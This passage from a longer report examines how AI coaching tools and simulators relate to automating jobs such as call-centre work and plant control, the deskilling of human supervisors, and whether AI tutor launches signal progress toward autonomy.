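These policies could learn in a simulator without examples from people because engineers can calculate much of a plant's behaviour from physics and chemistry, and its sensors measure most of what the operators care about, such as purity, pressure and steam use. The policies also controlled only a few valves, which made trial and error practical. In surgery, by contrast, soft tissue is hard to simulate and good work is hard to score.

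The projects still drew on human experience in other ways. At Yokkaichi, engineers used records of the operators' past work to help check the policy, and veteran operators judged its recommendations. The records came from the working plant, not from training sessions. In the Korean studies, the fixed rules and limits came from written procedures.

As in aviation, recordings of trainees might be more useful for the work these policies leave out. Lee lists detecting faults, diagnosing their causes and choosing between responses among the abilities that a fully automated nuclear station would need. Instructors already stage such faults for one crew after another. A log of those sessions would record which readings each crew checked, what it tried and how long it took to find the cause. A developer could then compare the crews that succeeded with those that failed.

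## Call centre coaching software that became an automated agent

At Yokkaichi, operators spent six months entering the policy's recommendations by hand before it moved the valves itself. The step from advice to action is even smaller in a call centre that answers customers by written chat, because the software's recommendation is the reply. A worker may click to send it, but the software could send the same text without the click.

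Companies that sold software for coaching call centre staff have since begun selling automated agents, programs that talk to customers in place of staff. The companies' own accounts do not establish that coaching data was used to train these agents, although the change in products looks like a clear case of training software becoming a replacement for the people it trained.

### An assistant trained on the best workers' chats

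In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied an AI assistant for the technical support staff of a large American company that sells business software. Most of the staff worked in the Philippines and answered questions from small-business owners in the United States. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Only the worker saw the suggestions, and could use, edit or ignore them.

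The assistant's supplier, which the study does not name, started with OpenAI's language model GPT-3. It trained the model further on past chats, labelled with results such as how long they took and whether they solved the problem. It gave extra weight to chats by top performers, whose habits, such as a tendency to ask more questions before proposing a solution, are hard to write down as rules. It then trained the model to favour replies that showed empathy and pointed to the right documents.

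The loss given earlier for behavioural cloning counts every recorded action equally. The supplier's exact formula is not public, but a simple way to favour the best workers is to give each recorded reply i a weight w:

$$L(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,[-\log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)]}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here s is the conversation so far and a is what the worker wrote next. If top performers wrote 20% of the replies, and each of their replies has a weight of 3 while every other reply has a weight of 1, their replies carry 0.6 out of 1.4, or 43%, of the total weight, so the policy learns to write more like them.

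The supplier introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Workers first had to attend a three-hour session that only two people could teach, and the budget limited the number of places, so members of the same team started at different times. On average, 5% of a team had the assistant in October 2020 and 70% in January 2021. The researchers could therefore compare changes in workers' results when they got the assistant with changes among colleagues who did not yet have it. Their data covered 3 million chats and 5,172 workers, 1,636 of whom used the assistant.

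With the assistant, workers solved 15% more problems an hour, an increase of 0.30 from an average of 1.97. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not improve significantly. Workers in their first month gained the most, and those with more than a year's experience gained nothing. Workers with the assistant did as well after two months on the job as workers without it did after more than six.

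Managers chose who got the assistant and when, so they might have favoured people who were about to improve anyway. The researchers checked this by using the date a worker's team first got access instead of the date the worker did, and the gains were at least as large. A small randomised pilot gave similar results.

The assistant seems to have taught workers as well as helped them. When it broke down, those who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Workers who had followed its suggestions closely showed this improvement, but those who had often ignored them did not. Breakdowns were rare, so these estimates are imprecise.

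### From suggesting a reply to sending it

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba that recorded how often staff sent suggestions unchanged. The four-week trial in early 2024 included 5,940 recently hired workers, about half of whom were randomly assigned an assistant. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Workers could send a suggestion with one click, copy and edit it first, or write their own reply.

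The average worker sent a suggestion unedited in about 22% of chats and edited a suggestion in 7%. Unedited use rose steadily during the trial, while editing stayed about the same. About 18% of workers never used the assistant, and 6% used it in every chat.

Access to the assistant cut the time to identify the problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. Customers gave slightly higher ratings but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Among the workers who previously had the highest ratings, using the assistant lowered ratings and increased repeat contacts. *Generative AI at Work* also found small declines in quality among the best workers.

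These figures do not show that the software could have handled 22% of chats alone. The workers graded its suggestions by choosing which ones to send. They also did the rest of the work, which could include contacting the seller or getting a refund approved. To do that work, an automated agent needs access to the company's systems and permission to change things in them.

Even a low error rate also adds up over a conversation. Alibaba's staff sent about 12 messages per chat. If 95% of an automated agent's messages were good enough, and errors were independent, only 54% of 12-message chats would contain no bad message. At 99%, 89% of chats would contain none. Some errors would do no harm, and the agent could correct others later in the chat, but a wrong promise of a refund may be costly to withdraw.

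An automated agent would also need a way to detect when a chat should go to a person. The assistant in *Generative AI at Work* made no suggestion when it had too little training data on a topic, and typically 30–40% of chats had no suggestions. These gaps are harmless when a person is already writing the replies, but a company using an automated agent would need staff on call to cover them.

Using an assistant can produce the data needed to improve it. When a worker edits a suggestion, the edit corrects one of the software's own mistakes and shows what it should have written. One manager told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that skilled workers at some call centres already reviewed suggestions and wrote better ones.

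Workers' chats may become less useful for training as staff rely more on the software. Staff followed 38% of suggestions on average, and the share rose over time even among the best workers, whose chats the supplier used for further training. If these workers stop thinking of their own answers, later versions will have fewer new solutions to learn from. The researchers found no sign of this during the study, but suggested that companies might need to pay people for contributing to training data.

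### What Cresta and Observe.AI say about their new products

Cresta, a California company founded in 2017, began with coaching software. Its co-founder Zayd Enam said in an interview in about 2021 with Greylock, one of its investors, that the founders' first project was software that learned from teaching assistants how to grade programming assignments. They then built a tool to guide a sales team at the software company Intuit during conversations with customers. Enam wanted AI to help staff, and thought it did not yet understand language well enough to replace them.

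In October 2024, Cresta launched AI Agent, which can handle customer calls on its own, according to *The Quiet Exit* (2025), an online article about the company. Brinks Home, a home security company, was an early customer and had used Cresta's assistant for human staff since 2023. Cresta calls this a move "From Augmentation to Automation" and writes that Brinks Home's "treasure trove of conversational data" helped AI Agent do well.

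Cresta does not specify how the data helped. Brinks Home could have used it to train the agent, choose which calls to automate, or test the result. Cresta also writes that models trained on data from phone calls made it easier to introduce its full range of products, but does not say whether AI Agent was one of those models. On its website, Cresta describes its whole platform as "trained on your data", without linking particular data to particular products.

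Brinks Home's automated agent needed a rebuilt set of help articles, good customer data, and software connections to the company's systems, according to Kolterman in *Our Own Zero to One*. Kolterman also writes that Cresta's assistant for human staff "set the standard" for how the company measured and supported the agent, but does not mention using coaching records as training data.

Observe.AI, another California company, makes software that scores calls and helps supervisors coach staff. In March 2025 it added automated agents for phone calls, which its press release, *Observe.AI Introduces VoiceAI Agents to Revolutionize Customer Experience* (2025), calls "a logical next step". The company says customers can use "existing customer interactions to quickly build, train, and test" the agents.

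This is a clearer statement than any from Cresta that recordings of human staff can help train their automated replacements. But a call centre can record conversations without coaching anyone, and Observe.AI does not mention training the automated agents on the data that coaching adds, such as supervisors' comments, scores, or records of which suggestions staff accepted.

Observe.AI says it also uses AutoQA, its software for scoring calls, to review every conversation that an automated agent has, and that the results guide further improvements. One customer, Affordable Care, reports that its automated agent has a "95% containment rate". Containment usually means that a call ended without a transfer to a person, so the figure does not show how many callers got what they needed.

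Cresta (2026) also announced a simulator in July that lets human staff practise difficult calls with AI agents playing customers. The simulations are based on a company's real conversations with customers. Like EpiSci's air combat software, Cresta's technology is now used for both training and automation.

### Fewer jobs worldwide, more in the Philippines

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, predicted at a Federal Reserve event in July 2025 that certain kinds of job would disappear, and gave customer support as the clearest example, according to HRD's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*. Employment figures published since then are mixed.

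*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data company Revelio Labs in October 2026, puts worldwide call centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show a fall from a year earlier. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call centre employment grew in line with other office work until the launch of ChatGPT. Since then it has stalled or fallen, while other office work has kept growing.

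The Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, is still adding jobs. Its call centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of nearly 4% to 1.68 million, according to industry figures that the economist J.C. Punongbayan reports in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Both sets of figures can be right, because companies may be cutting jobs in rich countries while moving work to cheaper ones. The Philippine total also includes business services other than call centres. Punongbayan warns that growth does not rule out losses from AI, since hiring might have been faster without it. The industry has cut its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, which Punongbayan attributes partly to the original being overambitious.

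A fall in employment does not prove that AI caused it. Jamaica's outsourcing industry lost a third of its jobs in two years, but its industry association blamed low productivity, a hurricane and a shortage of workers, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026).

### Would automated agents exist without coaching software?

Even if AI caused the whole global decline in employment, that would not show that coaching software led to it. Employment peaked 10 months before Cresta launched its automated agent and 15 months before Observe.AI launched its own, so these two products cannot have started the decline.

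Coaching software could also affect employment without becoming an automated agent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the company they studied could have answered the same number of questions with 12% fewer hours of work. But the software made workers' English more fluent, especially in the Philippines. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that such tools make it easier to trade labour between countries. The software might therefore reduce jobs in the United States and add some in Manila.

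General language models offer a simpler explanation for automated agents. Such a model can begin answering questions without coaching data once a developer gives it a company's help pages, a set of rules and access to customer records. Cresta says that its AI Agent combines language models with fixed business rules and uses "the best AI models available". A digest of VentureBeat's report on Observe.AI's launch, *Observe launches VoiceAI agents to automate customer call centers*, describes a mixture of the company's own models and technology from suppliers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

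Cresta's history fits this explanation. In 2021 it already had coaching software and large business customers, but Enam thought that AI could not yet hold a conversation at a human level. General models improved greatly before the company launched AI Agent in 2024. But Cresta also collected more conversations in those years, so the timing alone cannot separate the two causes.

Before turning to Cresta, Brinks Home tried to build an agent from standard call centre services and its own ChatGPT system, but the result was not good enough. According to Kolterman, the voice lagged, the model's behaviour drifted and its personality was inconsistent. Better engineering might have solved these problems without coaching data.

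Coaching data would probably help most with judgement that help pages leave out, such as how to calm an angry customer. *Generative AI at Work* offers some evidence that its assistant passed on this kind of skill. Among workers who had the assistant, the similarity between the messages of the least and most skilled rose from 0.55 to 0.61, where 1 means identical in meaning. However, the researchers did not compare the assistant with a version trained without the extra weight on top performers, so general training may account for some of the change.

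A direct test would be to build two versions of an automated agent from the same general model and recorded calls, and give only one the scores and corrections from coaching. SurgVIL made a similar comparison between policies trained with and without estimated movements. Neither Cresta nor Observe.AI appears to have published such a test.

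## What happens to the skills of the people who must supervise

Nearly all the physical systems described so far still need a person to supervise them. A safety pilot flew in the X-62A, operators at Yokkaichi can switch off the policy that moves their valves, and a surgeon would have to watch GR00T-H throughout. These people learned to recognise trouble by doing the work themselves. If a machine does more of it, they get less practice, and their successors may get hardly any.

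In controlled studies, students and programmers often learned less when AI did an exercise for them. The evidence that experienced professionals lose skills is weaker and more mixed.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. The operator's job is then mostly to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

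Taking over requires skills that fade without use, especially a sense of timing and of how large an adjustment to make. A practised operator moves a plant smoothly to a new setting with few actions, but one who is out of practice may overshoot, correct repeatedly, and then struggle to tell whether the fault or the corrections are causing the swings. Overseers also start with less information. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas an overseer may have to act at once. Takeovers also require more skill than normal operation because they usually happen when something has gone wrong.

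When little happens on a display, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on it for more than about half an hour. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.

Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of supervisors, because usually only the first people to supervise an automated plant have run it by hand. The veterans who judged the policy's recommendations at Yokkaichi had adjusted the valves by hand, but a new employee will get far less of that practice.

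Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them simulator practice. A crude simulator can teach a plant's basic behaviour, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. The better the automation works, the more of this training operators may need, because they will rarely have to intervene.

### Pilots remember how to steer but lose track of where they are

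Airline pilots are a natural test of this argument because they have worked with extensive automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varying how much automation the pilots could use and grading them in routine and unusual situations.

The pilots could still read their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They did worse at some of the thinking involved in manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Use It or Lose It*. In an older study that Casner and colleagues cite, pilots' cognitive skills had also deteriorated significantly after four months without flying.

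Larger studies are less reassuring about manual control. *Flying the Needles* (2016) concluded that automation erodes fine control, after 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an instrument approach by hand. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation, and found their performance below the standard for an airline transport pilot. Casner's team may have missed a moderate decline because it tested only 16 people. A pilot can also lose some precision and still have good enough control for most flights.

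None of these studies followed the same pilots from before they started using automation, so they cannot show exactly how much skill each pilot lost. But they suggest that an overseer's ability to work out what is happening may fade sooner than the ability to move the controls.

### Did AI make Polish doctors worse at finding growths?

A study of colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera, compared the same doctors before and after they started using AI. The doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and their detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

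In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting growths in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, while doctors got used to the software. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

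The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before the change (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. However, the number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination did not change.

The main weakness is that other changes at the same time may explain the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 and that tired or hurried doctors may find less. Poland had suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record.

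The results also show signs of regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The highest initial rate at any centre, 39.7%, fell by 12 points. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%.

The rate on days with AI was 25.3%, which was also lower than before the software arrived, though the difference was not statistically significant. The rate could have fallen because the doctors became worse and the software made up only part of the loss, or because the later patients had fewer growths to find. Comparing these centres with similar ones that had not introduced AI would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

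### A longer test in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. They used this measure in place of the adenoma rate because it needs no laboratory test.

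| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients.

This result does not rule out a loss, though. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from about 23% (a fall) to about 31% (a rise), so the data are consistent with a drop nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors also gained ordinary practice during the months of the study, which could have hidden a small loss.

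The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once doctors stop using the software. If so, the Polish doctors may have become less attentive on days without AI rather than forgotten how to find growths. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after the software was introduced.

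An October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), classes the Polish finding as a "signal" that needs further testing, which seems fair. Even a temporary loss of attention would still matter, because an overseer may have to take over without warning.

### Students who practised with the answers

Novices face a different risk, because they may never acquire the skill. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had practised.

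The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some students had only their notes and textbooks. Others could also use GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions to give hints without revealing the full answer. Teachers had also given it correct solutions and lists of common mistakes.

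| Condition | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less. Those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought it had improved their exam performance. Trainees' confidence and their scores while an AI tutor is available are therefore poor guides to whether the tutor is helping them learn.

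Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the correct answers and withheld them from students. The researchers argue that withholding them mattered more. Students using GPT Base most often just asked for the answer, and there was no sign that the program's mistakes during practice caused their lower exam scores.

### Programmers who could not find the bug

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar test with 52 programmers, who had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

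InfoQ (2026) reports that the group using AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while the group without it averaged 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person most needs when supervising an AI programmer. The group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own.

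Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
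| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked for explanations did about as well as those without AI, or better. But these groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been better learners.

Later studies suggest the same. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with the option to request its help, then without it again. People requested help more often when it was cheaper, and those who requested it did worse once it was no longer available.

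All of these experiments were short. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled studies can measure learning, but not at the scale at which people now use AI, and that companies' usage records cover that scale but do not measure learning. The paper states that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

### Trainees who learn to please the grader

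Third, trainees can learn how to score well without learning the job. Unlike the other two problems, this one makes the training records look better while the training is getting worse.

The Turkish students had a reason to copy answers from GPT Base, because their practice scores counted towards their final grades. Copying raised those scores but taught them little. Shen and Tamkin had a similar but cruder problem in their early trials. In one trial, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after stricter warnings. In another, some people worked out quiz answers from code shown in other questions, so the researchers split the quiz across several pages.

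Honest trainees can also fall behind on skills that aren't scored. The McGill students improved on the four measures their surgical tutor scored but fell behind on others.

Examinations without AI can reveal the difference. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests that does not enforce limits on AI. Most users improved more slowly if they practiced in a style associated with AI use, but this pattern did not appear among users linked to the teams for two international competitions that ban AI. The researchers suggest that the competitions select people who use AI to add to their practice and screen out those who use it as a replacement. These findings are correlations, and strong programmers may learn well however they practice.

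### When AI help leaves people better off

AI does not always weaken skills. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, but the difference between the ChatGPT and tutor groups was not significant.

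In the call centre study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, workers who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely kept some of their gains when it broke down, seemingly unlike the students in the Turkish study. Both groups could use ready-made answers, but the workers had to read each suggestion and decide whether it suited the customer, and they soon saw the customer's response, whereas a student could copy an answer and move on without reading it.

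Simulators are the best response to the lack of practice. An airline pilot may never have an engine failure in normal service but can rehearse dozens in a simulator, so a pilot today may be better prepared for one than a pilot who flew by hand every day and never had one. But Bainbridge saw that a simulator cannot reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, and therefore recommended teaching general strategies, for instance by staging rare events that the instructor knows about and the trainee does not.

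Some lost skills may not be worth keeping. If AI is always available and doctors get better results with it, what they can do alone matters less. In a Swedish breast screening trial that Sánchez reviews, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut scan-reading work by 44%. But this argument is weakest for overseers, because they have to act when the AI has failed.

Hints seem safer than answers, and learners should have to use the help they get, for example by explaining it or applying it to a new problem. Regular work without AI also seems sensible. Casner's team recommends extra practice in flight or in simulators, and some airlines encourage pilots to switch off the autopilot occasionally, according to Inside Science. But practice alone may not be enough. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their later examinations without AI, and their detection rate still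 fell. If AI was the cause, they may have needed feedback on what they missed as well as time without the software. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution" to deskilling.

### When the tutor and the overseer share a blind spot

Another danger arises if the same system trains operators, examines them and later does their job while they supervise. The supervisors could then lack any knowledge or skill that the system lacks.

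Suppose a chemical company's simulator includes sensors that go dead but none that slowly drift from the true value. A policy trained on it learns to rely on any sensor that still gives a reading. The AI tutor never sets an exercise on drift, and the grader gives high marks to trainees who respond quickly to the reading on the screen. When a level sensor drifts in the real plant, the policy keeps the displayed level steady while the tank empties, and the overseer, who has passed every test, doesn't notice the problem.

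An overseer adds most safety when their mistakes are unrelated to the machine's. If the policy fails once in 1,000 tasks and the overseer misses 10% of those failures, one task in 10,000 ends in an uncaught failure. Now suppose that a fifth of the failures come from gaps that the overseer's training shares, and that the overseer misses 90% of these. The share of failures missed becomes

$$0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.90 = 0.26$$

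Uncaught failures are then 2.6 times as common. The overseer's examination would still show a miss rate of 10%, because it has the same gaps.

No published study appears to have tested this. The closest evidence from training comes from Bastani and colleagues, who checked whether GPT Base's mistakes during practice carried over to students' exams. GPT Base got about half of the practice problems wrong, mostly because of faulty reasoning. Faulty reasoning lowered students' practice scores, but the researchers found no evidence that it lowered their scores on the matching exam problems.

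That is only mildly reassuring. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss of about 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, on problems where the program always reasoned wrongly. Many students also copied answers without studying them, so they had little chance to absorb the faulty method. A tutor that makes students think through its hints might teach them more, including its mistakes. The study could not test this with GPT Tutor, because teachers had given it the correct solutions.

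Medical studies show that an AI's mistakes can mislead people while they are using it. In experiments Sánchez describes, people read scans much less accurately when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Doctors trained to understand AI's limits still followed wrong advice. These experiments tested advice given during a task, so they do not show how well someone who learned the job from a flawed AI tutor would later work without it.

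A direct test would be fairly simple to run in a simulator. Researchers could remove one kind of fault from an AI tutor's exercises, randomly assign trainees to that tutor or a complete one, and have everyone supervise a policy with the same gap. People who had not built the tutor would need to write the final test, preferably from records of real accidents.

Sharing a system could also make overseers better. A developer knows many of the situations in which its policy failed during testing, and the tutor could turn each into an exercise. Overseers trained this way might recognise the machine's recurring mistakes sooner than someone who learned the job elsewhere. They would still need other training for failures the developer has not found.

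## Whether launching an AI tutor should count as a capability milestone

Forecasters and regulators look for capability milestones, observable events they treat as evidence that AI has reached a given level of ability. The launch of an AI tutor is a candidate because it is easy to observe, concerns a particular job, and might help outsiders predict how soon a machine will do that job alone.

The seven cases suggest that launching an AI tutor is weak evidence of progress toward full autonomy. Some tutors cannot do the job they teach, and several of the machines that came closest to doing a job alone were developed without an AI tutor. A forecaster would learn more from whether a system acts without a person choosing each step, and when an employer or regulator stops requiring a person to check its work.

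### The seven cases compared

The table shows which products of training (simulators, recordings, graders and examinations) developers went on to use for autonomous systems.

| Job | What training produced | What developers used | Evidence for the link | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic surgery | Recordings, skill scores, exercises | Recordings | Documented, but the trainees' share is unknown | Parts of a suture in the laboratory, with people watching |
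| Brain tumour surgery | Simulator, recordings, skill score | Nothing | None | Advice to students |
| Air combat | Simulated opponents, pilots' expertise | US: mainly expertise. China: recordings | US: documented. China: state media only | Supervised automation in a real F-16 |
| Air traffic control | Exercises, trainees' logs, examination | Examination, and logs to check the simulator | Documented | Simulator only, with no agent passing |
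| Airline and cargo flying | Simulators, recordings that are often deleted | Possibly simulators, at one company | One unsourced claim | Supervised flights by small cargo aircraft |
| Process plants | Simulators | Simulator software | Documented | Supervised automation of two valves |
| Call centres | Recorded conversations, call scores | Recordings and scoring software | Stated by one supplier; inferred for coaching data | Automation with a person on call |

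Materials from human training clearly helped a policy learn in only two of these jobs. In surgery, clips that came partly from trainees made a robot better at picking up needles. At the Yokkaichi chemical plant, the policy learned in software that Yokogawa also sells for training operators, although the companies do not say whether any trainee used that model of the plant.

A forecaster who watched only for AI tutors would have had both false alarms and misses. The McGill tutors for brain surgery have so far been a false alarm. The forecaster would have missed the Yokkaichi controller, because the plant used a conventional simulator to reach automation. Call centres fit the expected pattern best, since Cresta sold coaching software for years before it sold an automated agent.

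The time between training and automation varies too much to provide a useful rule. AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, 28 months after the AlphaDogfight final, and met a crewed F-16 nine months later. An agent on the X-62A did not intercept a real jet using live data from the aircraft's own sensor until April 2026, 68 months after the final. AlphaDogfight was also a contest between combat programs rather than the launch of a tutor, so these figures measure the time from simulator to aircraft.

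At Yokkaichi, the policy's main trial came about two years after the project started. Cresta released its automated agent about seven years after its founding. In surgery, Johns Hopkins and Intuitive published the JIGSAWS recordings in 2014, and the SurgVIL results, which used other recordings, came out twelve years later, in 2026. The first McGill tutor dates from 2020, and its developers have not reported a policy that performs surgery. An average of these intervals would mean little, because they start from different kinds of event and exclude every job that has not yet been automated.

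### What a launch can and cannot reveal

The best argument for counting tutors as milestones is that they appear early and in public. Companies announce them to attract customers, whereas a developer may keep an autonomous system secret until it works. Tutors are also built for real jobs. A tutor for distillation column operators shows that somebody has studied the work, decided what counts as doing it well and probably collected data on it. A high score on a mathematics benchmark is weak evidence of whether machines will soon run those columns.

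However, a tutor can have all of that and still be unable to act, like ICEMS, the McGill surgical tutor.

The seven cases are also a biased sample. Most of them attract attention because somebody built, or tried to build, a machine that does the job. Tutors that never led to such an attempt are much harder to find, since people rarely write about automation projects that did not happen. The seven cases can therefore show that training can lead to autonomy, but not how often it does.

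General models weaken the argument further, because a company that builds on one may not need coaching data. A tutor's launch could still give a forecaster evidence of progress in those models, but a forecaster who knows how good the latest ones are will already have counted most of that progress.

### How much should a forecast move?

The value of a milestone depends on how much more often it occurs in jobs where autonomy follows than in jobs where it does not. Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds:

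$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(\text{not }A\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid \text{not }A)}$$

Here A means that a job reaches full autonomy within, say, ten years, and E is the event the forecaster has seen. The first fraction on the right is the odds of A before the forecaster sees E. The second, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely E is if A is true than if A is false.

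Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 out of 100 jobs will reach full autonomy within ten years, so a forecaster who knows nothing else about a job gives it a 10% chance. AI tutors appear in 6 of those 10 jobs (60%) and in 36 of the other 90 (40%), so a tutor is 1.5 times as likely in a job that becomes autonomous. Of the 42 jobs with a tutor, 6 become autonomous, so a launch raises the forecast from 10% to about 14%.

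Suppose a more demanding event, such as a system doing most of the job in a realistic test, happens in 6 of the 10 jobs that become autonomous but only 9 of the other 90. The event is then six times as likely in jobs that become autonomous. Seeing it raises the forecast to 40%, because 6 of the 15 jobs where it happens become autonomous.

| Invented event | Jobs that become autonomous (10) | Other jobs (90) | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it does not |
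|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor launched | 6 | 36 | 14% | 7% |
| System does most of the job in a realistic test | 6 | 9 | 40% | 5% |

The launch of a tutor will also become less informative as tutors become more common. Language models have made a basic tutor cheap to build. If 9 of the 10 jobs and 78 of the other 90 had one, a launch would leave the forecast at about its original 10%.

Forecasters also need to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a company launches a tutor and a practice simulator, and each launch, taken alone, is three times as likely if autonomy follows as if it doesn't. Multiplying the two ratios gives nine, which would raise a 10% forecast to 50%. But if every such tutor comes with a simulator, the second announcement adds no evidence, and the forecast should rise only to 25%.

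Nobody appears to have measured the real ratios for AI tutors. A researcher could do so by listing a hundred jobs today, recording which ones have tutors, and checking after five and ten years which have become autonomous. This would avoid the bias in the seven cases because the list would include jobs that did not become autonomous.

### Questions to ask about a new system

Until somebody does that study, a forecaster can look for features that a system needs to do a job but not to teach it.

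**Does the tutor produce actions that a machine could carry out?** A machine could send a reply to a customer or follow a command to turn an aircraft left by 20 degrees. It could not act directly on "Keep your instruments closer together", because that doesn't specify the movement, which the student has to work out.

In a closed loop, the system's action changes the situation, and the system must respond to the result without a person choosing in between. Alibaba's assistant did not run in a closed loop, because staff decided which suggestions to send.

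When an AI takes the examination for human trainees, a failure may be more informative than a pass. The air traffic agent Hawk's failure on safety revealed a specific weakness, whereas a pass would not have shown whether it had the abilities that examiners take for granted in people.

Performance in a simulator may not carry over to real conditions. The surgical policies trained only on laboratory recordings did much worse on animal tissue than on a practice pad, so a forecast based on the pad would have been far too optimistic.

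Five of the systems described earlier show how the answers differ:

| System | Executable actions | Closed loop | Human examination | Outside the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICEMS surgical tutor | No | No | None reported | No |
| Assistant in *Generative AI at Work* | Yes, written replies | No, staff chose | None reported | Yes |
| Heron's agent in AlphaDogfight | Yes | Yes | None reported | No |
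| Hawk, second attempt | Yes | Yes | Failed on safety | No |
| Yokkaichi controller | Yes | Yes | None reported | Yes |

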